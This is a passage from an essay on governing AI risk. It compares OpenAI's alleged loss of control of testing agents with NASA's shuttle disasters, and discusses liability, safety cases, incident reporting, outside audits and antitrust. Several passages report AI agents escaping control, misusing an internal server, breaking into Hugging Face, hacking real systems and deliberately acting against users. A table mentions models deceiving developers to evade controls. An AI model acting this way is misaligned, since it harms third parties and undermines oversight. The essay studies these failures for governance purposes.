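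The total penalty would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would carry a maximum penalty of $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each of a million users who read a misleading promise counts as a violation, the maximum is $2.5 billion.

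OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. His point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. But following common practice is not a complete defense to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

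In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the two sides disagreed about how much OpenAI had disclosed. Bonta said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. External communications could not show which OpenAI team knew what in May and June, so a judge may have to order the company to produce its internal records.

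### Bad luck, paperwork and missing records

Critics of liability without intent object that it punishes bad luck. If a hundred companies run the same careful test and each has a 1% chance of an escape, on average only one will have to pay for a disaster. Juries also tend to find a warning more obvious once they know what followed, and OpenAI says it recognized the importance of the early signals only "with the benefit of hindsight". Negligence law answers part of this objection, since a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Strict liability makes the unlucky company pay, but otherwise the loss would fall on someone who had no say in the test and did not profit from it. A company that runs many tests can also insure itself. Bad luck is also hard to accept as the explanation for more than 80 losses of control, if they were serious.

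A better objection is that strict liability could discourage safety testing. Suppose Cedar's test would also teach the public something worth $400,000 about how dangerous its agents are. The test would be worth $700,000 in total, while the log and the remaining expected harm would cost $600,000. The test should go ahead, but Cedar would still expect to lose $300,000 and would cancel it. A legislature could avoid this by subsidizing useful tests or limiting liability for them. Negligence law would let Cedar run the test as long as it paid for the log.

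Defenses based on procedures can also reward companies for producing paperwork. A large company can afford a thick manual and regular training, but NASA's waivers showed that people can complete every form and still fly with a dangerous part. Courts and prosecutors can reduce this problem by asking whether a procedure works. Cedar could enter a fake warning in the infrastructure team's log and time how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop a test. If the warning never reaches anyone who can, courts and prosecutors should give the manual little weight as a defense.

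These rules differ in how much they encourage a company to keep internal records. Under collective knowledge, each log entry adds to the knowledge a court can attribute to the company, so Cedar would have been safer from liability if the infrastructure team had written nothing down. Negligence and management-failure rules give the company more reason to record and share what its staff find, and *Marchand* shows that a court can hold missing minutes against a board. Employees may still hesitate to write down concerns that could embarrass colleagues or help a plaintiff.

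Alabama's subpoena could add to that hesitation. It demands the name of every OpenAI employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, although three weeks earlier Alabama had signed a letter asking OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Investigators need witnesses, and these employees are probably the best ones. But Alabama could have first asked for the concerns with the names removed, and then for the names of only those employees whose warnings had gone unanswered.

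## What governance can change when there is no culprit

Courts and investigators usually act after the harm. To prevent further harm, a company or a regulator has to change the conditions in which many defensible choices add up to a disaster. NASA tried to do this after it lost the shuttle Challenger. Seventeen years later, in 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found much the same pattern.

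### From Challenger to Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. The shuttle's designers had not expected to lose foam, but some may have come off on every flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA replaced damaged heat-resistant tiles after each mission, so foam strikes came to look like a routine maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the fix a deadline that fell after the next flight, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

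NASA changed a good deal after the Challenger accident in 1986. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the managers responsible for the decision to launch retired early or moved to other jobs. NASA began recording every anomaly so that staff could track problems over time, opened all levels of the flight readiness review to engineers, and had astronauts sign the final approval. It also created a safety office at headquarters.

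The presidential commission had wanted that office to have its own money and direct authority over safety staff, but NASA gave it neither. In 1990 government auditors pointed out that safety staff at the space centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and NASA did not change this. The White House and Congress then held down the budget. NASA gave more of the work to contractors, cut its safety staff and dropped more than half of its mandatory inspections. Vaughan notes that the commission had blamed the schedule pressure on NASA's leaders and had not mentioned the politicians who set the budget.

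After the reforms, the paperwork lasted better than the authority. By 2003 the shuttle program had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. The board thought the reforms had even made people overconfident, because so many changes made the system seem safe.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms made flights safer. NASA flew 87 safe missions between the two accidents, compared with 24 before the first. But if the chance of a loss had been 2 in 113 on every flight, a run of at least 87 safe flights would still have happened about 21% of the time.

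### Who has to prove what

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but did not explain how, and without the photographs the engineers could hardly show that the wing was damaged. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, as it had on the eve of Challenger's launch. When people who want to stop must prove the danger, every safe flight counts against them, which helps make departures from the standard seem normal.

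One remedy is to make the people who want to go ahead with a project prove that it is safe. They write a safety case, a document that sets out what could go wrong and the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone outside their team checks the argument, and the project does not go ahead unless the checker is convinced. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

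The US Navy introduced a similar rule in 1963, after it lost the submarine Thresher. Under its SUBSAFE program, a submarine could not dive to its full depth until independent inspectors had recertified it. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, which had not been through the full certification. The drop is large enough to suggest that the program helped, though better submarines probably explain some of it.

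A safety case can also fail completely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it were formally required to show that the Nimrod was safe, but they did not take this seriously and assumed it was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

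For AI, Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, with new evidence of safety at each stage. At the invented company, the fourth manager would have had to show that seven weeks of testing was enough for the fourth model, instead of comparing it with the previous nine weeks of testing. They also recommend that staff imagine a disaster before each release and write down the decisions that could have led to it. But nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI model is safe. Anthropic's tests could not always establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and requiring proof might stop every release or lead companies to accept weak arguments.

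Regulators are usually less able than companies to judge such evidence. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) examines one response to this problem, which is to require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. Food companies, for example, have to identify and monitor the steps at which contamination could enter. Regulators can use this approach when firms differ too much for one required technology to work well and nobody can measure the result the regulator wants.

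Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to plan how to reduce a harm works for a while. Lori Bennear (2007) compared American factories in states that required them to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals with factories in states that did not. Releases fell further in the states that required planning, but the difference disappeared after about six years. The factories may have run out of cheap improvements, or the planning may have become routine.

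Most of the current AI rules work in this way:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before release. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so an equally capable model that needed less computing can fall outside it.
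- **New York's RAISE Act** is due to take effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements, a new oversight office, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.
- **The European Union's code of practice** for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a way to comply with the binding AI Act. Companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, assess each model against that standard, and send the results to the EU's AI Office.

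These rules make a company write down its own standard, and the state can then compare the company's conduct with that standard without having to prove that anyone meant harm. None of the rules makes a company convince a regulator before it releases a model.

### Who can stop the work

NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But the investigators found that managers sometimes ignored calls for a time-out, and that safety representatives at the key meetings mostly listened and agreed. When everyone is allowed to stop the work, each person can wait for someone else to do it, and whoever does takes the blame for the delay.

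The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and check each launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This would shield it from production pressure, since nobody in it would gain from an early launch.

NASA was slow to agree on a design. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said its first ideas "fall significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA eventually gave warrants to individual experts, each responsible for one system or engineering discipline. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as a program manager and could take a disagreement to headquarters. Government Executive's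 *Risky Business* (2005) reported private complaints about how long the warrant holders were taking to assess the next flight, which suggests that they were not approving it as a formality.

The warrants lasted about a year before a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority back into the ordinary engineering departments. NASA gave up the separate network of experts but kept part of the board's idea. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, people with technical authority still receive it by delegation from the administrator, and their funding still comes from outside the programs.

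The arrangement faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against a launch because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The mission returned safely. Whether or not he was right, Griffin took the risk deliberately. He had heard the objection and could have waited, and everyone knew the decision was his. An independent authority may not prevent a bad decision, but it makes it much harder for an organization to take a risk without anyone deciding to.

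AI companies face a weaker version of this requirement. The EU code calls for them to specify who oversees severe risks, who manages them and who checks that work, and to give those people enough resources. It also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions without retaliation. In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams by December 31. NASA had a safety office for most of the years between its two accidents and still had the second, so it matters who pays these teams and who can overrule them.

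### A safety lead for AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on assigning responsibility, using AI agents instead of people. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

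A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With the most capable model, the team's software caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. With the two least capable models, the gap was about one to five points.

Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed a danger they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better, but not consistently. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager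 write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

The results were less clear in a second task, recommending news articles. There, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which Anthropic made.

The experiment shows very little about human teams. The agents had no careers to protect, and nobody with a launch date to meet could overrule the safety lead. Each run was too short for anyone to grow used to a danger. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the right one, but a company would normally want several people to check a dangerous decision.

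Research on people suggests that a group can be about as likely as one person to respond to an emergency, even when each member is less likely to act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who thought that only they could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended. When they thought four others could hear it too, 31% did. But if five people each have a 31% chance of responding independently, at least one of them will respond 84% of the time. A safety lead may matter most when, unlike in the experiment, a problem requires someone to see the whole system.

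### How warnings travel

Several engineers' worried emails about Columbia's wing never reached the mission's managers. An analysis that took 40 minutes to present to one group became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. An organization can reduce this structural secrecy by creating a way to report warnings that doesn't depend on each manager in turn passing them on.

Aviation has such a route because of a crash near Washington in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

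The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts read the report, call the person if they need more detail, and remove identifying details. They then send alerts to people who can fix the problem and put the account in a public database. A person who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

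The system has received more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented, because airliners, training and collision warnings improved over the same decades. Its reports also can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Hospitals have had less success with reporting. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. They often had not thought of the rest as something to report. A reporting system works badly once people regard a danger as normal, which is when an organization most needs it.

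For AI, governments mainly require reports from companies rather than from individuals.

| Rule | Main events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar events | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm; serious cybersecurity breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

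The break-in at Hugging Face may have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. None of the three rules clearly covers the warnings of May and June, when agents misused a server inside OpenAI and nobody outside was hurt. Those warnings were the AI equivalent of United's near miss. SB 53 does require large companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and to pass those concerns to directors at least every quarter. This process could have brought the May observation to directors without going through several layers of management, although waiting a quarter would have been too long.

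A confidential system like aviation's would be harder to run for AI because there are few frontier companies. Removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity if only one company has a model that could do what the report describes. But companies have shared information about sensitive incidents with outsiders. For a report in May 2026, METR drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

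### Who checks from outside

An outside investigator can notice things that insiders no longer find strange. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the wreckage and recordings, interviews the people involved, publishes the evidence, names a probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline. Courts can't use its conclusions in suits for damages, which gives people somewhat less reason to hide what they know.

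The NTSB cannot order anyone to act. Regulators and companies have still adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations, though some would probably have made the same changes anyway. After a fire on an airliner in 1988, the NTSB recommended smoke detectors in certain cargo holds, but the FAA decided they would cost too much. The FAA required them only after a fire in a hold of that type brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996, killing 110 people.

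METR has called for similar investigations after serious AI incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead them, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would run the models themselves, read full transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. They would try to find out why the agents misbehaved, which training had encouraged it, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. A full investigation could take months. METR's questions are mostly about the model, whereas the NTSB would also question the people who let the June evaluation continue.

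Audits check a company before anything goes wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend examining the whole organization as well as its models, because harm can also come from how a company uses a model internally or makes decisions about safety. Auditors would see governance records and how the company divides its computing power. With that access, an auditor could have compared the 20% of computing power OpenAI promised its superalignment team with what the team received.

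Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet do an audit that thorough. They also want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them stop being true. NASA's experience shows why findings should lapse. In 1996 its outside safety panel concluded that a new contract with one large company had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the shuttle program's ability to manage risk.

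An auditor who depends on the company for money has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

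The companies that agreed to the White House deadlines have until December 31 to hire their own auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose auditors before anyone knows what the controls must achieve. An audit against a company's own framework could still reveal broken promises. But if the auditor cannot question the framework, the arrangement will resemble the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing.

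### What rivals may agree

These measures can all slow a company down, and a careful company may fear that its rivals won't slow down too. Competitors could remove that fear by agreeing on common limits, just as the two racing teams could agree not to cut their precautions. But American antitrust law makes such agreements risky.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so the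 companies' calls for legislation are probably lawful.

If AI developers agreed to go slower, safety may be a poor defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

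Before the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, though Altman saw no need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

How much antitrust law restricts cooperation between AI companies depends partly on what they want to discuss. Telling a rival about a flaw in a shared test environment doesn't hurt customers and should rarely cause legal trouble. Agreeing when to release the next model is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Guidance could make it easier for companies to share information about flaws, but they would probably need an exemption to agree on release dates, or a law that sets the same limit for everyone.

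There are precedents for both the hopes and the fears about cooperation between companies. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities founded an institute whose inspectors visit every plant and tell executives how theirs compares with the others. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though the government had also tightened its rules. But most utilities were local monopolies, so they did not risk losing customers to less careful competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those talks were also about a technology that protected the public, so an exemption from competition law for talks on AI safety would need to let a regulator read the minutes.

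### Can organizations prevent these accidents?

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good organization can prevent disasters in dangerous industries. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had remarkably few accidents, and called them high reliability organizations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. The board that investigated the Columbia space shuttle accident admired the Navy's reactor program for similar habits, such as requiring managers to look for objections themselves when nobody dissents.

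By 2003 that program had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. If the reactors were alike and independent, the method used earlier for the shuttle's 24 safe flights rules out a rate higher than about 1 accident per 1,800 reactor-years. This record is much better evidence of safety than NASA had before either disaster.

Perrow doubted that organizations could keep this up in the most complicated systems. He argued that people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but also need to follow central orders at once when a failure spreads quickly. Backup devices can make matters worse by adding new ways for parts to interact. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons, and his evidence of repeated near-accidents mostly supported Perrow. The Navy is also an unusually favorable case,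 because it had plenty of money for safety and faced no price competition.

Perrow's argument applies more to AI agents than to the companies running them. Thousands of agents can act in combinations that nobody planned, faster than a person can follow, so a company needs automatic limits as well as alert staff. But OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first warnings and the break-in. That was enough time for the company to stop and ask what was happening, whatever its agents did in the final hours.

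A more serious objection is that rules become rituals. Barkett and colleagues argue that drift happens through people following rules, so new rules alone are unlikely to be enough. The shuttle's readiness review required everyone responsible to sign, which the Columbia board thought left no one accountable. Checking reforms can also become a ritual. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that their group's item-by-item verdicts on NASA's progress could give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

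Some rules are harder than others to reduce to a formality. If a waiver expires after a year, somebody has to defend it again, whereas NASA's could stay on file for a decade. A written objection that the person in charge must answer by name leaves a record of the decision, as it did in 2006. Unannounced drills test whether people can stop the work, which a signature cannot show. All of these rules can still decay, but the decay is easier to see because someone can count the expired waivers and failed drills.

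SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks every year and explain any important change. That makes each revision visible, but a company can still compare each version only with the one before, as the invented company did with its tests. A regulator could easily fix this by asking for a table that starts from the first version. The invented company's table would show that testing fell from twelve weeks to six. A named executive would have to sign the table before the next release.
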